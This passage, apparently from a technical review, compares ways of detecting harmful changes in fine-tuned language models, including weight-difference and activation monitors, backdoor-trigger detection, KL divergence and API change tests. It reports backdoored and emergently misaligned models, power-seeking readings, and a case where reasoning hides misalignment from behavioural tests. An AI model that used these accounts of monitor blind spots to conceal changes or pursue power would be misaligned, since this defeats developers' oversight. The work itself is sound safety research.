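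On five models backdoored through reinforcement learning, they also compared it with BEAT, a black-box detector, and with a method that measured the size of the difference between the two models' activations.

| Monitor, at a false positive rate of 2% or less | Triggered prompts caught, worst to best model |
|---|---|
| Directions from the weight difference | 98.7% to 100% |
| Size of the activation difference | 11.5% to 97.4% |
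| BEAT | 0.3% to 32.0% |

This result clearly favors white-box access over one black-box method, although the ordinary conversations included jailbreaks and other text that is hard for BEAT to distinguish from triggers. It also suggests that the method can work even when reinforcement learning updates are nearly full rank, because a matrix can have thousands of non-zero singular values and still have its most important changes in the first 20.

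The monitor performed less consistently on models trained to forget a subject. It flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in one model, but only 36% of those about hazardous biology and cybersecurity in another.

These figures are for catching a behaviour when someone uses it. They don't show that a developer could use the monitor to find a backdoor in an update before release. For this, Zhong and Raghunathan suggest running a large set of conversations through the model and reading the ones that score highest and lowest along each direction. They tried this with a million conversations on the chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, using GPT-5.1 to summarise what the extreme examples had in common. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, OLMo had one and Llama had two. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of suitable replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

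The directions therefore pointed to a real habit worth testing, but the number of directions didn't rank the other two models correctly. The directions can also miss content that was in the training data. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of OLMo's sampled fine-tuning examples, but no direction's summary mentioned politics. Such an audit will also miss a backdoor if none of the million conversations contains its trigger.

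### Comparing an update with a known behaviour

A developer who is worried about a particular behaviour can build a direction for it in weight space. Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger do this with contrastive weight arithmetic. They fine-tune two copies of the same checkpoint, one on examples of the behaviour and the other on examples of its opposite, and subtract one update from the other:

c = δ⁺ − δ⁻.

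Whatever the two updates share, such as learning the format of the examples, cancels out. A new update δ then gets the score

cos(δ, c) = δ·c / (‖δ‖ ‖c‖).

In a model with two weights, if δ⁺ = (3, 2) and δ⁻ = (3, −2), then c = δ⁺ − δ⁻ = (0, 4). An update of (6, 0) has length 6 but scores 0, while an update of (1, 1) has length 1.4 and scores 0.71. Fierro and Roger mainly add or subtract c to change a model's behaviour, and offer only preliminary evidence that such a score can detect emergent misalignment.

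Drake and Eberstadt's results give some idea of how well a related comparison works. They took a direction in activation space that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones, and measured how much of each weight update lay along it, compared with a random update of the same size. The ratio was 3.7 for LoRA training of the instruction-tuned model on insecure code, 1.7 for LoRA on secure code (the matched benign control), and about 1.4 for full fine-tuning on either kind of code. Only LoRA on insecure code, which had the highest ratio, caused much misalignment.

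A single direction may be less useful when the harmful change is more spread out. For a model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the researchers rebuilt the update from its largest singular directions, testing the model as they added more. Misaligned answers became steadily more frequent, so no small set of directions accounted for the whole effect. The directions also differed between kinds of harmful data. After a correction for the uneven spread of activations, the directions for insecure code and bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other pairs had 0.12 or less.

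To compare several directions at once, *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) uses a subspace alignment score. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ hold the top k singular vectors of two updates to the same matrix, the score is

(1/k) ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖².

The overlap score is 1 if both sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random sets of 20 directions in a space of 4,096 would score about 0.005 on average. A harmless update will probably score well above that, because fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint tend to change similar parts of a model. To interpret the score, a developer would need to compare it with scores from updates known to be harmless.

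Changes in direction during training have been less informative. Turner and colleagues reported a sudden turn in the adapter's weights around the time misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues looked for such a turn by comparing the adapter's movement over the five steps before each point with its movement over the five steps after. They saw one sharp turn at about step 200 of the first training phase, but it didn't coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. In later phases, the direction swung back and forth whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

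## Why internal change and changed behaviour can come apart

The distance between a model's weights before and after an update is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed, and the same is often true of the distance between its activations. An update can rearrange activations without changing the model's answers, and it can also change those answers while barely affecting an internal measurement.

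### Changes that later layers cancel

Take a network with only two layers. The first computes the hidden activation h = W₁x, and the second computes the output y = W₂h. Let Q be a rotation and Qᵀ the reverse rotation. If an update replaces W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Qᵀ, the new output is

y′ = W₂QᵀQW₁x = W₂W₁x = y.

Suppose h is (3, 1) and W₂ is (1, −1), so y is 2. Rotating h by 90° gives (−1, 3), and the old second layer would output −4. If the update also changes W₂ to (1, 1), the output is 2 again.

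The same trick works in language models, and *QuaRot* (2024) uses it to make them easier to compress to 4 bits. A transformer also contains nonlinear steps, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the adjusted weights undo the rotation before each of these steps and restore it afterwards. The normalisation step in most recent models divides a vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. Models with an older version of this step, which also subtracts the average entry, need rewriting before they can be rotated. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a rotated model gives the same output as the original for every input.

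A developer who rotated a model in this way would get false alarms from per-prompt shifts, weight distance and frozen probes, but not from CKA.

Rotations are not the only internal changes that can leave a network's behaviour the same. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every set of weights that solves a task equally well in a two-layer linear network, and found that the hidden activations can take almost any form. They also trained a network to classify handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted labels on the training set.

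Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such contrived internal patterns, and representations can vary less without changing the outputs if the network must also tolerate small random errors in its weights. In the linear networks, the solutions that best tolerate these errors all have the same pairwise similarities between their representations of the inputs. When Braun and colleagues added noise to the weights of digit classifiers with identical outputs, those with rescaled or superfluous units lost accuracy faster. Quantization introduces similar errors, so an internal change that later layers cancel could still affect behaviour when the developer next compresses the model.

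### Drifting codes in the brain

Neuroscientists have found a similar effect in animals, called representational drift. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes an experiment by Driscoll and colleagues on mice that had learned to navigate a T-shaped maze almost perfectly. Neurons in the posterior parietal cortex gradually changed which part of the maze they responded to. Decoders trained on one day's recordings did worse on recordings from more distant days, much as a frozen probe can fail after an update. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* lists similar findings from the hippocampus and from olfactory, auditory, visual and motor areas.

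*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* discusses one proposed explanation, which is that the activity drifts in directions that don't affect how the rest of the brain reads it. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* summarises others, including noisy learning that moves the brain between equally good solutions. Some of the drift may also reflect changes in the animal's state. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* points out that gradual changes in attention, arousal or running can alter neural responses.

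A developer can avoid that last problem by keeping the prompts and settings the same. The brain research shows that a working system can drift internally while its behaviour stays the same, but it is little help in estimating how much harmless drift fine-tuning causes.

### Small changes that flip an answer

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final vector f with that token's vector g. Suppose that, for a borderline request, a token that begins a refusal scores 5.02 and one that begins a compliant answer scores 5.00. If g₁ and g₂ are the vectors for these two tokens, the gap between their scores is f · (g₁ − g₂), so only movement of f along g₁ − g₂ can change it. If g₁ − g₂ has a length of 2, moving f by 0.02 in the opposite direction lowers the gap by 0.04, and the compliant token then scores higher. Moving f by 50 at right angles to g₁ − g₂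 has no effect on the gap.

Suppose a model is choosing between two first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer, and a small internal change lowers the refusal token's probability from 50.5% to 49.5%. If the model always picks the most likely token, its choice flips. Because the model continues from the token it picked, this can turn a refusal into a full answer. If the model instead samples the two tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the chance of a refusal falls by only one percentage point.

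Small random shifts will push some prompts towards refusal and others towards compliance, so the overall refusal rate may not change much. This could explain why Kaya's 8-bit copies worded most of their replies differently but showed no significant change in harmful compliance. A small shift in the same direction on every prompt is more dangerous, because every flip between refusal and compliance moves the overall rate the same way.

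### Dormant changes and readings that miss a change

An update can also change how a model responds to inputs that the reference prompts don't include, as in the earlier example of a weight that only ever multiplied 0. Braun and colleagues did this to their digit classifiers by altering only the weights for input directions absent from the training images. The altered networks gave the same outputs as the originals on those images but made more errors when the researchers added noise to the inputs.

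Activation monitoring can detect a cancelled change but not a fully dormant one. Behavioural tests also miss the dormant change, so only comparing the weights would reveal it. Klabunde and colleagues similarly warn that two models may agree in behavioural tests only because the test inputs are easy to classify.

Behaviour can also change while an internal measurement stays the same. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) followed a model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The share of problems solved on the first try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share solved at least once in 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. A probe for reasoning errors had an AUROC of up to 0.833 at the middle layers, and its profile across layers was nearly the same at every checkpoint. The same method could distinguish early checkpoints from late ones at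 the output, so it was able to detect change. The improvement must have involved something the probe didn't measure.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that if two representations are similar enough for reconstructing the input, they are also similar for every task derived from it. This result concerns the information available in the activations, so behaviour can still change if an update alters how the later layers use that information. Conversely, two models that are similar on one task may differ internally because they keep different information that the task doesn't need.

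### What it means for an internal signal to come first

A common argument for internal monitoring is that activations cause behaviour, so activations must change before behaviour does. For example, *CANARY* states that harmful fine-tuning leaves an identifiable trace in hidden states before its effects appear in outputs.

When a model processes a prompt, its middle layers run a fraction of a second before the output, but this doesn't mean that activations change earlier in training than outputs do. The weights saved at step 100 determine both the activations and the output probabilities at that step, so the activations can't change at step 100 and only affect the output at step 200. An internal signal can be "earlier" than a change in behaviour only in the sense that a monitor can detect it after fewer training steps, or with a smaller share of harmful data.

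An internal change can easily appear to leave behaviour unchanged if the behavioural test is insensitive. Suppose an updated model gives a harmful answer 0.5% of the time. The chance of finding none in 300 independent samples is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. With 72 answers, the number Nghiem and colleagues used, the chance is about 70%. It takes about 600 samples to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Yet this model would give about 5,000 harmful answers in a million replies. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) makes the general point that when a behaviour is much rarer than 1 in n, a test with n samples nearly always finds no cases.

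An update can also change a model without changing its text when the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Suppose the top token leads the second by 3 points, and an update reduces the lead to 0.5. The model still chooses the same token, but if only these two tokens are plausible, the second token's probability has risen from about 5% to 38%. If the lead shrinks by 0.025 at each training step, it reaches 0.5 at step 100, and the text doesn't change until just after step 120. A monitor that measured the lead could raise an alarm long before then.

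*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of behavioural test matters. The researchers fine-tuned four models with LoRA on helpful replies, harmless replies or a mixture. At each checkpoint, they treated the activations for a fixed set of prompts as a cloud of points and measured how its clusters and loops had changed. In the three models without earlier instruction training, the activations reorganised substantially while refusals of harmful prompts stayed at about 2% to 3%, a level the researchers treat as noise.

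Internal change came before output change, but this lead almost disappeared when Malhotra and colleagues measured output by next-token probabilities instead of refusals. The fastest internal change came five steps before the fastest output change in five of nine runs, and at the same checkpoint in the other four. They saved checkpoints every five steps, so five steps is the smallest lead they could have measured. The point of fastest change also isn't the point at which a monitor could first detect the change.

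The early internal signal also contained little information about what the models were learning. In the three models whose training was repeated with different seeds, the early changes were statistically indistinguishable whether the training data was helpful, harmless or mixed.

### Output probabilities have the same advantage

In the example of the shrinking lead, a developer could have detected the change from output probabilities alone. Small gradual changes are a reason to use continuous measurements instead of counting bad answers, but those measurements don't have to be internal.

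Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested how sensitive output probabilities can be to changes in a model. They made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights. Their method sends the single-letter prompt "x" several times, records the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens, and compares the averages for two versions of a model. It had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for a method that compared 50-token replies to 25 prompts. It could detect a single step of full fine-tuning, although every method had difficulty detecting LoRA updates. Like a mean shift, a difference in log-probabilities doesn't show whether the change is harmful.

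Output probabilities can also measure a specific harm. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability pᵢ that request i draws out a chosen behaviour, even if the behaviour never appears in a sample. The chance of at least one failure across n requests is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each request has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, a thousand requests have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Jones and colleagues used the highest failure probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger one. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The version of the method that uses the least compute needs only one pass through the model per request, but someone has to specify the harmful output in advance.

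Internal readings may still have an advantage over next-token probabilities when the prompt gives the model no reason to behave badly. For example, any harmful reply to a question about the weather is very unlikely, so a harmful tendency may hardly affect the next-token probabilities but could still show up along a trait direction. Testing this requires comparing both measurements on the same checkpoints. Wang and colleagues' experiment with 5% bad data and *CANARY*'s main experiment did not make this comparison, because they measured behaviour from generated text.

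### When similar outputs imply similar activations

If two models give exactly the same output probabilities, their last-layer activations must be closely related. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, set out why. Let f(x) be a model's final vector for input x, and g(y) its vector for token y. The model's probabilities satisfy

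ln p(y | x) − ln p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)),

where y₀ is any fixed token. Choose as many other tokens as f has entries, and let the columns of L hold their differences g(y) − g(y₀). If a second model, with f′ and L′, has the same probabilities, then

Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x).

The same matrix therefore converts one model's final vectors into the other's for every input, provided that the final vectors and the token differences each span the whole space. This is plausible because a language model has far more tokens than its vectors have entries. A linear probe retrained on the last layer could then do equally well on either model.

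Models whose output probabilities are only nearly the same can still have very different internal representations. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models that favour the same tokens but arrange the token vectors in a different order. Lengthening the token vectors gave the top token nearly all the probability, so the arrangement of the others hardly affected the KL divergence between the models' outputs, which fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between the models' final vectors never rose above 0.001.

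Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that if a different output measure, logit distance, is small enough, the two models' final vectors must be nearly linear transformations of each other. Logit distance is the root mean square difference between the models' token scores, after centering each set of scores. It counts a change in an unlikely token's score as much as an equal change in a likely one's.

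KL divergence can limit the logit distance d only if every token has at least some minimum probability τ. The bound is then

d² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) × KL.

With 128,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/128,000, so the multiplier is at least 70 million. Even with a KL divergence of 0.001, the upper bound on d² would be at least 70,000, which is useless in practice.

The problem also appeared in trained networks. "Student" image classifiers were trained to copy a "teacher" that could identify birds and whose activations also encoded attributes such as crest colour. Students trained to minimise KL divergence matched the teacher at identifying birds, but linear probes on their activations could identify the attributes only slightly better than chance. Students trained on logit distance preserved much more of this information. An updated model starts from the reference checkpoint's weights, so it will probably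 keep more of the old structure than a student trained only on a teacher's outputs.

These proofs cover only the last layer. Developers might use probes, trait directions and sparse autoencoders, many of which read earlier layers, where the corresponding theory is still an open problem.

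## How well monitoring inputs and outputs does

Without access to a model's internals, a developer could monitor what users send to it or compare the outputs of the old and new versions. Internal measurements are worth the extra access only if they reveal something these methods miss.

### What an input monitor can detect

Many companies already monitor the inputs to their deployed classifiers, because a classifier trained on last year's data may do badly on this year's. *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2024) describes DriftLens, a drift detector for classifiers of text, images and audio. DriftLens first runs historical data through the classifier and records the embeddings, which are activations from an internal layer. It fits one normal distribution to all the embeddings and a separate one to the embeddings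 for each predicted label. After deployment, it fits the same distributions to each new batch of inputs and raises an alarm if they are too far from the historical ones.

The Fréchet distance is a standard measure of how far a distribution has shifted. For one-dimensional normal distributions with means μ and μ′ and standard deviations σ and σ′, it is √((μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)²). If the mean moves from 0 to 3 and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 5, the distance is 5. DriftLens, which uses this distance, did better than earlier detectors in 15 of 17 tests and ran at least five times faster.

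Greco and colleagues explain the main limit of such methods by splitting the joint probability of inputs X and correct labels y:

P(X, y) = P(y | X) P(X).

Without correct labels for the new data, a detector can measure only P(X), the distribution of inputs. When COVID-19 broke out, a classifier that sorted tweets by topic received many tweets about a new subject, which changed P(X). But if doctors revise their advice on aspirin, patients may keep asking the same questions even though the correct answers have changed, and the detector will miss the change.

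Updating a model doesn't change the distribution of its inputs, P(X), so a detector that reads the raw inputs, or uses a separate encoder that never changes, gives the same reading whichever version of the model is running. DriftLens uses the classifier's own embeddings, so an update would probably set it off, but the alarm alone wouldn't show whether the model or the traffic had changed. Holding the inputs constant would resolve this, but the method would then be comparing activation statistics rather than monitoring inputs. Input monitoring is still useful for checking whether the prompts in an old safety test resemble what users now send.

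### KL divergence between two versions

The KL divergence introduced earlier, KL(p‖p′) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / p′(y)), compares the reference checkpoint's next-token probabilities p with the updated model's p′.

Suppose that for the next word after "The patient should take two tablets every", the old model gives "four" a probability of 60%, "six" 30% and "eight" 10%, and the updated model gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The KL divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. It would be 0 if the two distributions were identical. A developer would average the result over many positions and prompts.

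KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. The formula above is the forward KL, which weights each token by its probability in the old model. The reverse KL, KL(p′‖p), uses its probability in the new model. Suppose the old model begins a refusal 99.99% of the time and a compliant answer 0.01% of the time, and an update changes these to 90% and 10%. The forward KL is about 0.10 and the reverse KL about 0.60. Forward KL is better at detecting behaviour that the model has lost, while reverse KL is more sensitive to behaviour that used to be very rare. A developer worried about new harmful behaviour has reason to compute both.

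There is no universal threshold for a worrying KL divergence. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares 1.5-billion-parameter models before and after training and reports that KL divergence could vary by orders of magnitude between models and kinds of prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends tracking forward KL on a small fixed set of neutral prompts. It warns that a higher value means only that the model has changed more, and that comparisons between runs make sense only at matching training steps.

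### The contest between KL and internal distances

*RL's Razor* makes the most direct comparison of output and internal measurements. In it, Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting. They needed hundreds of training runs, so they used a small three-layer network. They trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

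The digit task had many equally good solutions, because any even answer was correct for an even digit and any odd answer was correct for an odd digit. In supervised fine-tuning, the researchers chose particular answers, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. In reinforcement learning, the network could settle on any correct answers. Each method produced about 500 models, including checkpoints saved during training.

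For each measurement, the researchers fitted a quadratic curve to the amount of forgetting and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
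| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Activation change, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Activation change, sum of absolute values | 0.52 |

The output distances used only inputs from the new task, so KL divergence on digits predicted how much the network had forgotten about clothing. Activation distance did worse partly because its relationship with forgetting differed between training methods, whereas the relationship between forward KL and forgetting was nearly the same for all of them.

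The researchers also changed the KL divergence deliberately. For supervised fine-tuning, they used the correct answers closest to the original network's output distribution. The resulting networks forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, although changing the answers may have affected more than the KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning tends to keep KL divergence low because the model learns from its own answers. Let S be the set of correct answers to a question, and p(S) the total probability the old model gives them. For any distribution q that always answers correctly,

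KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p(· | S)) − ln p(S),

where p(· | S) is the old model's distribution restricted to correct answers. The last term is the same for every q, so the smallest possible divergence comes from keeping the old model's preferences among the correct answers. Sampling answers from the old model and discarding the wrong ones gives exactly this distribution. If the old model is right half the time, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on another model's answers can end up much further away.

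### How far the result reaches

In language models, forward KL explained less of the forgetting, with an R² of 0.71. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy. They ran the full comparison with weight and activation measurements only in the small network, so it isn't known how much worse those measurements would predict forgetting in a language model.

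The internal measurements in the comparison were also simple, and didn't include probes, trait directions or learned features. A more refined similarity index, the nearest-neighbour version of CKA, gave a more promising result. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the similarity between the original and updated language models was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, even though the two updated models did about equally well on the new task. The model also forgot less after reinforcement learning, which agrees with these scores but doesn't show that the index could predict forgetting across hundreds of runs.

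A more important limit for safety is that the study measured lost abilities, and a model can keep its scores on all six benchmarks while becoming misaligned. The experiment doesn't show that KL divergence on the new task predicts whether a model will start giving dangerous advice.

*RL's Razor* also tested whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. The changes looked sparse after training in the 16-bit format BF16, but not after the same training in 32-bit precision, which produced models that performed just as well. The researchers concluded that rounding had erased small updates, and Miahi and Belilovsky's later measurements support this explanation.

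Rounding can still affect how quickly a model learns. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning at low learning rates progresses more slowly in BF16 than in the finer-grained FP16, and that stochastic rounding closed the gap. With this method, an update that covers 1% of the distance to the next 16-bit value has a 1% chance of moving the weight there, whereas ordinary rounding would leave the weight unchanged.

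### Later tests of the link with forgetting

Later studies agree that reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting, but they disagree about whether KL divergence predicts how much. In the experiments in *GFT* (2026), supervised fine-tuning had both the largest KL divergence on the training data and the most forgetting, while two other methods stayed closer to the original model and caused less forgetting. This supports the link, but three methods in the expected order are weak evidence for a general law. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the law to prove further results, so it isn't a replication.

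*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that the link doesn't always hold. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained to follow instructions better, supervised fine-tuning lowered its performance on other tasks by 27.8%, compared with 3.4% for reinforcement learning. Adding a KL divergence penalty to reinforcement learning made little difference in nearly all cases. The paper instead attributes the smaller loss to training on the model's own recent answers. With supervised fine-tuning, the model also forgot little if it generated fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but forgot a lot if all the answers came from the original model.

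*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested the link between KL divergence and forgetting by training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on documents and measuring forgetting in mathematics and instruction following. With invented news articles, the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.54. With biomedical documents, it was negative in three of four cases, and as low as −0.55. Each correlation came from only six data points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level. These results don't refute the law, but they give a developer little reason to rely on it.

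Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that the skills a model had gained most from post-training were generally the ones it lost most when fine-tuned again. The correlation between gain and loss was above 0.8 in three of the four models and 0.56 in the fourth. They didn't test refusals, but refusals also come largely from post-training and may be just as easy to lose.

A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by measuring KL divergence on old tasks instead of the new one. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that the two quantities are then equal under certain conditions. Suppose the old model's probabilities p matched the true frequencies of the answers. The average loss on the old task was −Σ p(y) ln p(y), and after the update it is −Σ p(y) ln p′(y). The increase is

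Σ p(y) ln p(y) − Σ p(y) ln p′(y) = KL(p‖p′).

*RL's Razor* measured KL divergence on the new task because nobody can list everything a large model has learned. A safety assessment, however, uses a specific set of prompts, which the developer can keep. KL divergence on those prompts measures how far the update has moved the model from the responses the developer assessed. Harmless changes in wording also raise it, so a high value justifies checking the answers but doesn't prove harm.

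### Detecting a change through an API

Customers and auditors often have only an API, which returns text and sometimes the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. With those log-probabilities, they can use the tracking method described earlier and compare two periods with a permutation test. Chauvin and colleagues need repeated samples because log-probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, depending on which other requests the server is processing.

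Testing log-probabilities every hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the method that compares longer replies and $332 for one that scores answers to 100 algebra questions. The algebra test had an AUROC of 0.878, not far below the 0.915 for log-probabilities. LoRA updates were probably hard to detect because they were so small. After one training step on Qwen2.5-0.5B, full fine-tuning had moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as LoRA had.

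In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the working endpoints they tried on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned log-probabilities. They therefore developed a method that needs only the output text. It uses border inputs, prompts for which the model's two most likely output tokens have almost equal probability.

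Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, makes such prompts extremely sensitive. If one token leads another by a score of g at temperature T, and no other token is plausible, its probability is

1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)).

Suppose an update turns a tie between two tokens' logits into a lead of 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.5%. At 0.01, it rises to 88%. If the token had already led by 3, its probability at the low temperature would be almost 100% both before and after the update, so the change would be undetectable.

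The method finds border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those whose first output token varies. It then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, and later checks sample each prompt three times. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year and had an AUROC of 0.90. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. After a single step of fine-tuning, the border-input method's AUROC was still 0.87.

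These methods also appear to work on commercial services. Log-probability tracking found 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints over more than four months, almost all in open-weight models. Two providers replied to questions about the changes but wouldn't give details, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The border-input method found eight lasting changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public notice that the provider had replaced Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with a different model. A later, larger search found border inputs on 78% of the endpoints, but the method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first token.

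Both methods help a customer detect that something has changed. They are less useful to a developer, because it already knows that it has updated its model and neither method can even distinguish a change in the model from a change in the server.

### Which output measurements the white-box studies beat

A developer can monitor outputs in three ways. The first is to sample replies and compare their text, which shows that the replies changed but not whether the change is good or bad. The second is to have a person or another model grade each reply. This is the most direct way to measure harm, but rare harms require many samples. The third is to read the output probabilities, which avoids the noise of sampling. If the chance that a reply begins with compliance rises from 1% to 2%, a developer can read the new probability in one pass, whereas sampling would take about 2,300 replies from each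 version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. However, the first token may not show how the rest of the reply will go.

Studies of internal monitoring have compared their readings with different kinds of output measurement.

| Internal reading | Output measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trait directions (Nghiem and colleagues) | Training loss | Trait monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints, loss missed 47.0% |
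| Trait directions (Nghiem and colleagues) | Graded answers to 72 questions | Same checkpoint in 16 of 24 dangerous runs |
| Toxic persona feature (Wang and colleagues) | Graded answers to 44 prompts | Feature rose at 5% bad data, when the graded test still showed 0% |
| Average activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | Questions put to the models | Agent identified the training subject in 91% of models, compared with 39% |
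| Sparse autoencoder score (*CANARY*) | KL divergence, for spotting harmful prompts | AUROC of 0.96 for both |
| Shape of the activations (Malhotra and colleagues) | Next-token probabilities | Fastest change five steps earlier in five of nine runs, same checkpoint in four |
| Activation distance (*RL's Razor*) | Forward KL, for predicting forgetting | R² of 0.55, compared with 0.96 |

Internal readings most clearly outperformed training loss and small samples of text. They did only slightly better than output probabilities at best, and much worse in the small network. These comparisons cover different tasks, so they don't establish that output probabilities are better in general. In particular, Nghiem and colleagues didn't compare their trait monitor, which is the strongest internal result on misalignment, with KL divergence.

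A single KL value would probably perform worse than that monitor, because it measures only the size of a change, while the monitor uses seven readings calibrated on labelled runs. A fairer comparison would also use several output readings, such as KL divergence on different kinds of prompt and the probabilities of chosen harmful replies, calibrated on the same runs.

Kaplan also criticises how researchers have tested internal detectors, including trait monitoring, persona vectors and *CANARY*. None of the studies Kaplan reviewed includes a null test, which checks how often a detector finds drift where there is none. They also don't measure how behaviour changes as the amount of harmful training increases in steps, or calibrate the scorer that judges the behaviour.

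Future studies could include output probabilities with very little extra work. Researchers already have to run both models to record activations on the reference prompts, and continuing each run to the last layer also gives the next-token probabilities.

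## When reasoning hides a change that internal readings show

Kaplan ran the checks that earlier studies of internal detectors had left out, on a model that can reason in writing before it answers. When the model reasoned first, its answers seemed unaffected by training data that was up to three-quarters harmful. The same weights gave far more misaligned answers with reasoning turned off, and their activations had shifted too.

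### A behavioural test with a known margin of error

The study used Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering or answer directly, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned both with LoRA on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of questions paired with a subtly harmful answer instead of a correct one. Everything else stayed the same, so each model's version trained only on correct answers is a benign control for its other versions.

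The main behavioural test measures self-interest by checking whether the model declines offers of more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. It has 30 questions, each in six wordings, and another model labels every reply as aligned or not. Behavioural drift is how far the share of aligned replies falls below the benign control's.

Each version answered every question twice. Two samples from the same model should show no drift, and on self-interest they typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as chance would predict. Kaplan also gives the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time:

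(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The smallest detectable drift was about 3 points with reasoning on and 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off, where the replies varied more. Halving either figure would take four times as many questions. A better grader would hardly help, because relabelling 600 replies gave the same label 98.5% of the time.

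### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Kaplan used Nghiem and colleagues' code to take the internal readings at one layer, with reasoning off. The table shows Qwen's reading for power-seeking, the trait closest to self-interest, as a percentage of the full shift from the benign control to the version trained only on harmful answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | Drift with reasoning on (points) | Drift with reasoning off (points) | Power-seeking reading | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
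|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | 20% | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 49% | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 71% | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 94% | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 100% | 7% | 54% |

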